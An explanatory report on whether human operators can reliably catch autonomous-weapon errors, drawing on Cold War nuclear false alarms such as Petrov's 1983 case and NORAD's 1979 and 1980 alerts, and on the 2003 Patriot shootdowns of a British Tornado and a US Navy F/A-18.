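# Human operators as a safeguard for autonomous weapons

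## What operators are expected to do when an autonomous weapon fails

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without "further intervention by an operator", meaning the person who runs the weapon. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly to defend against missiles and rockets. Paul Scharre (2016) reported in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, that at least 30 countries had such defences.

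All weapons sometimes hit the wrong target. The military calls this an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The victims may be civilians or friendly forces, and soldiers call the latter case friendly fire or fratricide. In a tense stand-off, the wrong target may also be an enemy unit that nobody wanted to fight yet.

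Governments and armed forces often say that a trained, responsible person can step in when an autonomous weapon makes a mistake. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, relied on the same idea in February 2026 when it refused to supply the models for fully autonomous weapons. It said that the models were not reliable enough, and that without proper oversight nobody could count on such weapons for the judgment that professional troops show every day. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) argues instead that the pitfalls of these weapons remain when a person is involved. Much of the disagreement is about what the person can do, which depends first on where the weapon's designers have put them.

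### In, on and out of the loop

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles from the ground to shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Suppose its radar detects an object flying fast towards an airfield, and its software labels the object a hostile missile.

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the operator is *in the loop*. The battery tracks the object, classifies it and proposes to engage it, but does not fire unless the operator acts.

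In Patriot's automatic mode the operator is *on the loop*, which engineers also call supervisory control. The battery fires unless the operator halts it, although the crew can still abort the missile in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory whose work on Patriot goes back to the late 1970s, describes this mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) as mostly all-or-none, with few points where the crew can influence what the software does.

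*Out of the loop* means that nobody can authorise or stop the shot. Scharre asks readers to imagine a Patriot battery that works this way, although the real one does not. The people at the airfield would learn what it had hit only afterwards, and if it had mislabelled the aircraft, it could mislabel the next one in the same way.

The first two arrangements differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. With a distracted operator in the loop, the battery holds fire, perhaps when it should have fired, whereas with a distracted operator on the loop, it fires without anyone having checked the shot. The American definition counts on-the-loop weapons as autonomous, so a reader cannot tell from the word "autonomous" alone whether anyone is watching.

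Militaries accept the riskier default because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve every step of the engagement, and a large salvo could overwhelm a crew that tried. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief makes the same argument for Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that destroys incoming drones without separate approval for each one. It argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. The article also warns that an operator can formally remain in the loop long after there are too many targets for anyone to review.

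### The argument for the operator

Laid out in steps, the case for relying on a person runs as follows.

1. Automated weapons are brittle. They cope badly with situations outside those that their makers designed or trained them for.
2. War produces situations that the makers did not foresee.
3. A person can bring in outside information and context that the weapon lacks.
4. So a skilled person who is able to intervene limits the harm when the weapon goes wrong.

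Few specialists would dispute that autonomous weapons are brittle. Hawley attributes this to software's limited ability to handle ambiguous cases, which therefore fall to the crew. Systems that learn from data can fail in ways that are harder for an operator to anticipate. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment in which image-recognition networks identified patterns resembling static as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. An operator would not think to watch for this mistake because no person would make it.

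Tests can miss conditions that cause a system to fail. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific, whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line. Everybody knew about the date line, but the tests had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software. In war, an opponent also looks for such gaps, using false signals or behaviour chosen to trick the machine. The Department of Defense lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure.

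An episode from the Kosovo air campaign illustrates the third premise. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E aircraft went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia. One launched a weapon that an officer in the aircraft steered using a camera in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar. The coordinates had come from the air operations centre, and a weapon that only followed them would not have turned away.

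Scharre calls the operator a fail-safe, a part of the system that limits the damage when another part fails. He accepts that the operator may not notice a failure until it has happened. He points out that Patriot crews in 2003 did not prevent two shootdowns of friendly aircraft but did prevent many more. On this view, the operator is useful mainly for preventing further wrong shots after the first, which is a weaker claim than people often take Scharre to be making. Preventing later shots helps little if the first is catastrophic, as it could be with a nuclear weapon or a misread border incident.

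### How much harm a failure can do

Scharre's main question is how much damage a faulty weapon could do before a person regains control of it. He calls this its damage potential. It rises with the power of the warhead, the rate of fire, the ammunition on board, the area within reach and the delay between the fault and the correction. Scharre gives no formula, but for one weapon that has begun to pick wrong targets, a simple version would be:

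*wrong attacks = the smaller of (attacks per minute × minutes until someone stops it) and (missiles on board)*

Suppose a hypothetical launcher carries 16 missiles and attacks two wrong targets a minute. If an operator must approve every shot and notices the problem after the first, the launcher makes one wrong attack. If the operator is on the loop, supervising the launcher and able to stop it, but needs three minutes to work out what is happening, it makes six. If nobody can intervene, it makes 16.

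Scharre compares weapons that hunt enemy radars and could all share the same seeker and software. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew must launch it at a known or likely radar. If its software mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one, it has little time or area in which to find the wrong target. The Harpy circles for more than two and a half hours and dives into a radar it has found on its own. It can hit only one wrong target, because it destroys itself in the attack, but it has far more opportunity to find one, and its owner may not be able to call it back. Scharre also imagines a reusable drone that carries several missiles and stays up for 8 to 24 hours. If a person must approve each target by radio, that person can halt the drone after one bad shot. Otherwise, it could keep firing at wrong targets until it runs out of missiles. The software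 error is the same in each case, but it can do more harm when the weapon can act on it for longer and over a wider area.

The sum also has to include every other weapon of the same type. A flaw in one copy of the software is probably in all of them, so a fleet can repeat the same error many times, perhaps on the same day. Even a weapon that handles 9,999 of every 10,000 encounters correctly will attack wrongly about 100 times in a million encounters. People make mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same mistake in exactly the same way.

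Operators who learned the same drills and see the same mistaken label on the same display do not judge it independently. Hawley writes that crews trained by rote become brittle in the same sense as the software, which suggests that an army's training can reduce the variety among operators that Scharre relies on.

### Five conditions for an intervention

The fourth premise refers to a *skilled* person who is *able to intervene*, and the argument depends mostly on those words. For an intervention to succeed, at least five things have to be true. The list is original to this report, though each item has support in the research on automation.

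1. *The operator is present and connected.* Somebody is at the controls and, if the weapon is far away, the link to it works. Jamming can break a link, and communication under water is difficult to begin with. Designers then have to choose what the weapon does alone. In Scharre's terms a fail-safe weapon attacks only targets that a person has already approved, a fail-dangerous one may also defend itself, and a fail-deadly one goes on choosing new targets.
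2. *The operator notices the fault.* In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a repair tag covered the light that would have shown a closed cooling valve. The staff took eight minutes to discover it, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms.
3. *The operator understands the fault.* Noticing is not enough. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 realised within eleven seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings, at a point when the aircraft was still flying normally. They went on misreading what it was doing until it was too late, and all 228 people on board died.
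4. *There is time to act.* Scharre compares some supervision to giving an inattentive passenger a steering wheel in a self-driving car at motorway speed. The American definition of an "operator-supervised" weapon takes this condition for granted, since it describes a weapon that operators can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 doubted that AI targeting leaves people enough time even to check what it produces, as Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported.
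5. *The operator has the authority and the means to stop the weapon.* A crew beside the launcher can disable it by hand. A remote operator has to go through software, which an enemy may have penetrated. Authority matters as much: an operator who must first ask a superior can stop the weapon only as fast as the superior answers.

An intervention needs all five at once, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose that each condition holds 90% of the time and that they are independent of one another:

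*0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59*

An operator who appears 90% reliable on each of the five conditions would manage a full intervention about 59% of the time. To reach 90% overall, each condition would have to hold about 98% of the time. High reliability on four conditions can't make up for low reliability on the fifth. If four hold 99% of the time and the fifth holds half the time, the operator would manage a full intervention about 48% of the time.

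The 90% is an illustration, since nobody has measured these figures for a real weapon, and the assumption of independence simplifies the calculation. The operator would succeed 90% of the time if the conditions always failed together, and 50% of the time if they never did. More seriously, the conditions may hold much less often during a weapon failure, when the operator needs them, than on an ordinary day. The jamming that confuses a seeker can also cut the operator's link, and a mass attack that strains the software leaves the crew with less time.

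### Why watching a machine is hard

The officer over Serbia met all five conditions. He was also already steering the weapon, so he was watching the picture and had his hands on the controls. Automation removes that advantage, because an operator who only supervises has to notice the same steeple after hours in which nothing happened.

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of this difficulty. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers tend to see operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest, and loses the routine work that would have provided practice.

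The operator's attention is the first thing to fail. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Keeping a log does not solve the problem either, because operators can write numbers down without taking them in.

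Without practice, operators gradually lose their skill at manual control and their ability to recall how a system behaves, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may no longer be an expert. Yet people take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. They also have to take over without already knowing what the system is doing. The crew of an air-defence battery may have only seconds to work this out, whereas operators who ran a plant by hand might, as Bainbridge noted, arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing.

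When a computer makes decisions faster and from more information than a person can handle, the operator checking it cannot follow its reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the army installed the computer because human judgment was too slow or too poor for the task, it is not obvious what the operator should base a refusal on.

Many operators will therefore go along with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It need not come from laziness, since trusting a system that has been right for months is sensible except when it fails. Later experiments have measured how often people show this bias. Telling crews to be more suspicious is also risky, because a crew that trusts the software too little can hold it back during the kind of mass attack the army bought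 it to handle.

The usual remedy is training, but Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training because operators learn so little on the job. Simulators cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her point to reliance on training and procedures in general, which can also enlarge the problem it was meant to solve. Strauch's later review is titled *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*. From his experience with Patriot, Hawley came to believe that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and he was no longer sure what adequate training would be.

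## Nuclear false alarms caught by duty officers, 1979 to 1983

The best evidence that an operator can stop a machine's mistake comes from the Cold War. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet computers gave false warnings of nuclear attack, and each time the officers on duty worked out that no attack was happening. The most famous of these officers is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. Keating writes that people who ask for a human in the loop on nuclear weapons presumably have someone like Petrov in mind.

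### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's new system of early-warning satellites. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. Shortly after midnight an alarm sounded, and the system reported a missile heading from the United States. It then reported four more, as Sweeney (2022) recounts in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*.

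The system had mistaken sunlight for rocket flames, as *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, by Geoffrey Forden of MIT, explains. American satellites looked down on the Earth's surface for the heat of rocket motors. Soviet satellites looked at the edge of the Earth, where a missile would stand out against black space once it had climbed five or ten miles. This angle reduced the risk of false alarms, because light reflected from clouds or snow had to pass through much more air. That night, however, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible towards the satellite. A computer program should have filtered out the reflection but failed, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Oko had entered service only the year before, and this may have been the first time the alignment occurred.

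Petrov probably did not keep the alarm from his superiors, although he does in many accounts, including those of Forden and Keating. The computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically. In the fuller version, which draws on interviews with Petrov, he called the command centre above his own and insisted that the alarm was false. That took courage, because he was contradicting the computer without knowing why it had raised the alarm, and Oko's designers were proud that computers assessed the signals instead of people.

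He later gave several reasons. He had heard repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, and he said "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He distrusted Oko, whose builders had rushed it into service, according to DePastino, who writes for a veterans' organisation. Ground radars had not confirmed a launch, although this meant little at first, because radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. He also spoke of a funny feeling in his gut.

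Petrov had trained as an engineer, but his stated reasons suggest that this training played only a limited part in his decision. Knowing that Oko was new and unproven made it easier for him to believe that the computer was wrong. His strongest argument, however, was that the computer had reported too few missiles for an attack, given what he had learned about American war plans. An officer with no technical training could have made the same argument, since it did not require understanding the fault.

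Petrov's superiors questioned him intensely and praised him, then reprimanded him over paperwork and moved him to another post. He said the affair had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. The Soviet Union apparently responded by launching satellites into a different orbit to watch the missile fields from a second angle.

### The simulated attack of November 1979

The American system already used two kinds of sensor. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor and ground radars tracked the missile itself. Because the sensors relied on different physical effects, the same thing was unlikely to fool both. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, analysed the data and passed the results to the Pentagon, a backup centre and Strategic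 Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. These posts also received some sensor data directly.

On the morning of 9 November 1979, the screens showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. At least ten fighters took off, missile crews received a preliminary warning, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, the 1979 false alarm happened while staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulation somehow reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. The usual explanation is instead that somebody loaded a training tape into the wrong computer.

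Since the simulation imitated a real attack, NORAD's staff could not immediately tell from the display that it was false. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described how officers checked the warning in a memorandum to President Carter, attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a note by Odom, a White House military aide. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that their direct sensor data did not fit the warning. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had seen no launches and the radars had found none of the 200 missiles. In less than six minutes, the officers judged the attack spurious. Low tensions with Moscow helped by making officers sceptical from the beginning, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

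Brown's account may be too favorable to NORAD. The National Security Archive has headlined another set of documents with the claim that NORAD concluded, eight minutes after the warning appeared, that an "attack was underway", which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. The mistake was also preventable. NORAD officials had asked for a separate computer for testing, but their request failed for lack of funds. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) reports that the Air Force set up a separate test site for $16 million after the alarm.

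### The faulty chip of June 1980

To check its communication lines, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message formatted like a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980, a chip costing less than 50 cents began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never displayed the false numbers.

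At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. Hart and Goldwater write that SAC staff called NORAD, which had no indication of a launch. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. SAC's screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles and later 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

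Within minutes, all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. Officers gave the senators three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers.

Yet the alert went on for about half an hour. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, puts NORAD's first all-clear at 2:28. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a conference of more senior officials at 2:49, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific two minutes later. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, false warnings recurred and SAC's crews started their engines again. SAC continued that alert for 13 minutes after the Pentagon's conference ended.

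The 2023 reconstruction concludes that a human in the loop guarantees nothing, because the crews kept following their checklists when the sensors showed no attack. Senators Hart and Goldwater instead considered starting the engines a prudent, reversible step, since bombers have only minutes to escape a real attack. Their case is good for 3 June but weaker for the second alert, when NORAD already knew that its equipment was producing false warnings. The crews judged the data correctly, but their procedures gave that judgement too little effect. Before June, SAC's duty officer was instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterwards, in most conditions, he was instructed to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first.

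### How much an alarm should count

On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the American west coast indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon (Odom, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, 1979). The radar had actually detected a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

Confidence of this kind describes how closely a signal resembles a missile. An officer needs to know how likely an attack is, given the signal, and this also depends on how rare attacks are and how often false alarms occur. Bayes' rule puts these together:

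*P(attack, given an alarm) = P(alarm, given an attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)*

P(alarm) is the overall chance of an alarm, whether true or false. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 10,000 on any night, that the system detects 99% of attacks, and that it raises a serious false alarm on one peaceful night in 200. That false alarm rate means about two a year, close to the two or three computer and communications faults a year that NORAD described to Hart and Goldwater. In 10,000 nights, there would be one attack and about 50 false alarms. Only about 2% of alarms would therefore be real, even though the system detects nearly every attack.

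Besides the alarm itself, Petrov knew that it showed only five missiles and that ground radars had detected nothing. If a real first strike would appear as only five missiles 5% of the time, and a false alarm would look that small half the time, then seeing five missiles divides the odds of an attack by ten. If ground radars would miss a real attack 5% of the time and detect nothing on 99% of peaceful nights, then the lack of a radar detection divides the remaining odds by about 20.

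The result depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes an American review which found that Soviet leaders believed the United States might be developing the ability to strike first. An officer who shared this fear might have initially put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100.

| Evidence so far | Chance of attack, calm period | Chance of attack, severe crisis |
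|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 0.01% | 1% |
| Satellite alarm | 2% | 67% |
| Only five missiles | 0.2% | 17% |
| Ground radars silent | 0.01% | 1% |

In a calm period, the officer can dismiss the alarm fairly safely before the radars can provide any evidence. In a crisis, the chance of attack is still one in six after accounting for the small number of missiles, and it returns to its starting level only when the radars detect nothing. A second sensor is therefore most useful when the operator already fears an attack.

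The second sensor has to be independent of the first, though. Another satellite viewing from the same angle might have detected the same bright clouds. In June 1980, screens at several command posts showed missiles, but the same faulty equipment fed all of them, so the extra screens added almost no evidence of an attack. The second sensor also has to be able to detect the missile. A ground radar can't detect a missile below the horizon, so if it detects nothing before the missile would have cleared the horizon, the odds of an attack don't change.

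### Limits of the evidence

These officers had an easier task than someone supervising a weapon that fires by itself. The computers only issued warnings, so no missile was launched if an officer hesitated over a false one.

It is also unclear how much depended on Petrov. The World reports that only his doubts stopped the Soviet Union from launching a retaliatory strike, but this probably overstates his role. At least three more levels of command would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet planning relied on retaliating after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. On that view, the alarm could at most have led to a preliminary command that prepared the forces to retaliate. Forden, however, thinks that a false report of hundreds of missiles might have led to a mistaken launch. Petrov did not know that night what would happen if he confirmed the attack.

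These three cases also don't show how often duty officers catch false alarms. People remember the errors that someone caught, whereas a missed error might have started a nuclear war with few survivors to record it. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages caused by computer faults.

The crews showed that they could reject a false warning, but no real attack ever came to test whether they would recognise one. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, and an officer who dismissed every one without looking would have been right every time. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead crews to ignore a real one, and Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of "complacency" about them.

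Luck may also have helped. The National Security Archive summarises the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that officers might have reacted more dangerously if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise in March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, and one of them caused an alert.

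Different crews in two countries caught false alarms caused by a simulation, a broken chip and sunlight on clouds. They had similar advantages, which explain the catches better than luck does. They could compare the alarm with something the fault had not affected, and they had minutes to do it. According to the records, American officers rejected the warnings largely because the sensors had detected nothing. Petrov's case fits this pattern less well, because he relied more on his idea of what an attack would look like, but he too had other sensors that could contradict the satellites.

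If this explanation is right, operators should do worse when either advantage is missing. The false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship in 2026, which Keating describes, put military planes in the air before anyone discovered the error. Time can run short even when the sensors are good. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, but one from a submarine can arrive much sooner. Odom wrote that the radar alarm of October 1979 made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022). Crews supervising automatic guns have had only seconds to act.

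## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

NORAD's officers had minutes to compare a warning with data from a second kind of sensor. When American forces invaded Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot crew might have only one radar, poor communications with headquarters and a minute or less to decide. Within two weeks, Patriot batteries had shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times, the computer reported an incoming missile that did not exist, and nobody stopped the engagement.

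### A mode designed for nuclear war

Patriot entered service in January 1984, mainly to shoot down aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, where an operator had to authorise each shot, it worked much like its predecessor, Hawk, with somewhat more computer help. Automatic mode, where Patriot fired unless an operator halted it, was a much bigger change. Hawley once asked an engineer at a main contractor where the rules for automatic mode had come from, and the engineer said they came from Safeguard.

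The United States briefly deployed Safeguard, its first operational defence against ballistic missiles, in the 1970s, then gave it up under an arms treaty with the Soviet Union. Once a person authorized it to engage, Safeguard's computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system meant to intercept the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space, in a war where commanders would have accepted very high risks. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace also full of friendly aircraft. Its computer must classify each *track*, the radar's record of one moving object, as, for example, an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and mistakes are much more likely there than at the edge of space.

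Hawley took part in studies suggesting that Patriot's automatic mode was too brittle to use against aircraft, and the Army originally told units not to use it. The mode stayed in the software because it was available and might be useful in a war with the Soviet Union. In the Gulf War of 1991, crews switched to automatic so that upgraded Patriots could fire at Iraqi Scud missiles in time. Critics disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit, and there were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army was still very pleased with Patriot after the war, and by Hawley's account its pride led to complacency and then to reliance on automatic mode.

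Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the trouble this could cause, but he says he failed to persuade the people who developed Patriot and its training. After the shootdowns, a warrant officer who had helped investigate them told him the paper had predicted everything. The Army Research Laboratory did not publish the paper until 2005, so this account depends partly on Hawley's memory.

### The British Tornado

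Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the pilot began his descent, Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent a radio query, got no reply and fired in self-defence. Both men on board died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

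The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. A Tornado descending towards a Kuwaiti airfield met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

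The radio query was part of identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which an aircraft replies to a signal with a code that marks it as friendly. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. The battery could send a Mode 4 query, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The equipment had worked when the ground crew tested it before take-off. The battery could not use Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes.

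The crew also could not easily ask anyone else, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that this poor connection might also explain the missing codes. It concluded that the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a reply, if they had had a wider picture of the air traffic.

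The crew did query the IFF, but this added little information because Patriot's computer had already treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The lack of a reply was also weak evidence. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

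Petrov had doubted his computer partly because five missiles did not look like the attack he expected. The Patriot crew could similarly have asked whether Iraq was likely to fire an anti-radiation missile at them, but their training had covered generic threats rather than specifically Iraqi ones. According to a British press report in the AI Incident Database, nobody fired such a weapon at coalition ground systems at any point in the war, though the crew could not have known this on the third night.

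According to the British board, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its users, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The difference matters because the board believed that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. If the crew had a minute, they might have avoided the shootdown by waiting. But waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had been a missile, and the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

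US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The Navy F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before the system fired again. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, so the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This effectively put a person back in the loop. However, crews were used to switching a launcher to "ready" to prepare for a shot, and the same action now authorised one.

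On 25 March, an American F-16 fired a missile at a Patriot radar that had illuminated it, according to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004). The Defense Science Board says the aircraft's crew mistook the battery for an enemy one. Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, wrote in his last e-mail home that avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his main concerns (UPI, 2003).

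White was flying his F/A-18 back from a mission over Iraq on 2 April when the Patriot system falsely detected a ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The battalion's tactical director, who oversaw the batteries' engagements, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired.

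The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that destroys its target by hitting it. It switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight. The seeker found no ballistic missile where the computer had sent it, but it did find White's aircraft. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

Other accounts attribute more of the decision to people. A 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, found that the Patriot system recommended firing and that the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Central Command's investigation found that two batteries had misidentified the aircraft and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* notes that the public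 summary gave no further detail on the violations.

In Hawley's account, nobody consciously decided to shoot at that moment, so a clearer control might have saved White. The Center for Naval Analyses concludes that an operator did decide to shoot, in which case a more sceptical one might have refused. Hawley's team read documents from the official inquiries and interviewed people who knew the system, and he explains in detail how an order to prepare became a launch. Neither account describes anyone checking whether the reported incoming missile was real before the launch.

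The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to request permission, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. The batteries fired no more missiles, and luckily Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

Hawley's account weakens Scharre's point that Patriot crews prevented many further shootdowns, because it suggests that the Air Force prevented many of them by taking the decision away from the crews. The standby order, an earlier attempt to add human control, had failed within eleven days.

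### Two wrong shots in eleven

Hawley counts eleven engagements by American Patriot units in the war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two, or 18%, were mistaken and killed friendly aircrew. The Defense Science Board nevertheless called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the Iraqi missiles caused damage.

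Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days. The Defense Science Board put this at roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units in the area, each flight could pass several radars, so even a very rare error would probably happen somewhere. A simple sum, which treats each sortie as one encounter with Patriot, shows the scale:

*expected false alarms = sorties × chance of a false alarm per sortie*

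*41,000 × 0.0001 ≈ 4*

Patriot could therefore handle 99.99% of friendly flights correctly and still produce about four false alarms. Operators would have to catch nearly nine in ten of these to bring the expected number of wrong shots below one half. Most crews would not see one during the whole war, since the four would be spread across about 60 units. The 0.0001 rate is only an illustration, but the problem does not depend on the exact figure. Operators can hardly learn to recognise such errors from experience, because few of them have ever met one on duty.

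The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's way of operating suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the war in Iraq. The system operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board also found that air defence systems shared far less information than people tended to assume, so a battery could be "very much alone". It recommended fixing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control.

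### How the Army had prepared its crews

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air defence branch, asked how to keep crews vigilant when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about operators who trusted the machine completely and did not take in what their screens showed. Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent the summer and autumn reading the investigations, interviewing people and watching crews train, and found that the Army had taught the operators much of this behaviour.

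The problem began with the design. Developers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the crew, as Bainbridge had warned designers tend to do. In Hawley's view, they paid little attention to what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them or how to train anyone for them. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, and developers looked for technical solutions but did not fully correct the fault. The Army relied on crews to catch these errors but did not cover them in training or procedures.

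Training made this worse. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for relying on "rote drills" when crews needed to exercise judgment. Crews learned to fight an air battle much as they learned to pack up and set up their equipment, by repeating a fixed sequence until they made no mistakes. Passing the drill counted as being ready for combat, so a crew could feel competent and satisfy its commanders without ever having practised disagreeing with the computer.

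After the 1991 war, the Army also staffed Patriot crews with less experienced people and gave them less training. It tended to assign inexperienced people to key posts, both in the battery's control station and in the battalion centre above it. Yet software upgrades were making Patriot more complicated, and the crews' work was shifting from operating the weapon to supervising it.

The Army board wrote that Patriot was "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard", while the British board described the crew that attacked the Tornado as fully trained. These descriptions can both be right, because the crew had completed the Army's required training, but it had not focused on identifying false alarms.

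Hawley had been warning about Patriot since 1992, so he had an interest in seeing his warnings confirmed. The Army board's reports are classified, so the public knows some of their harshest conclusions through his writing. But the British board and the Defense Science Board, which did not share his interest, also criticised the way the Army trained crews to trust Patriot.

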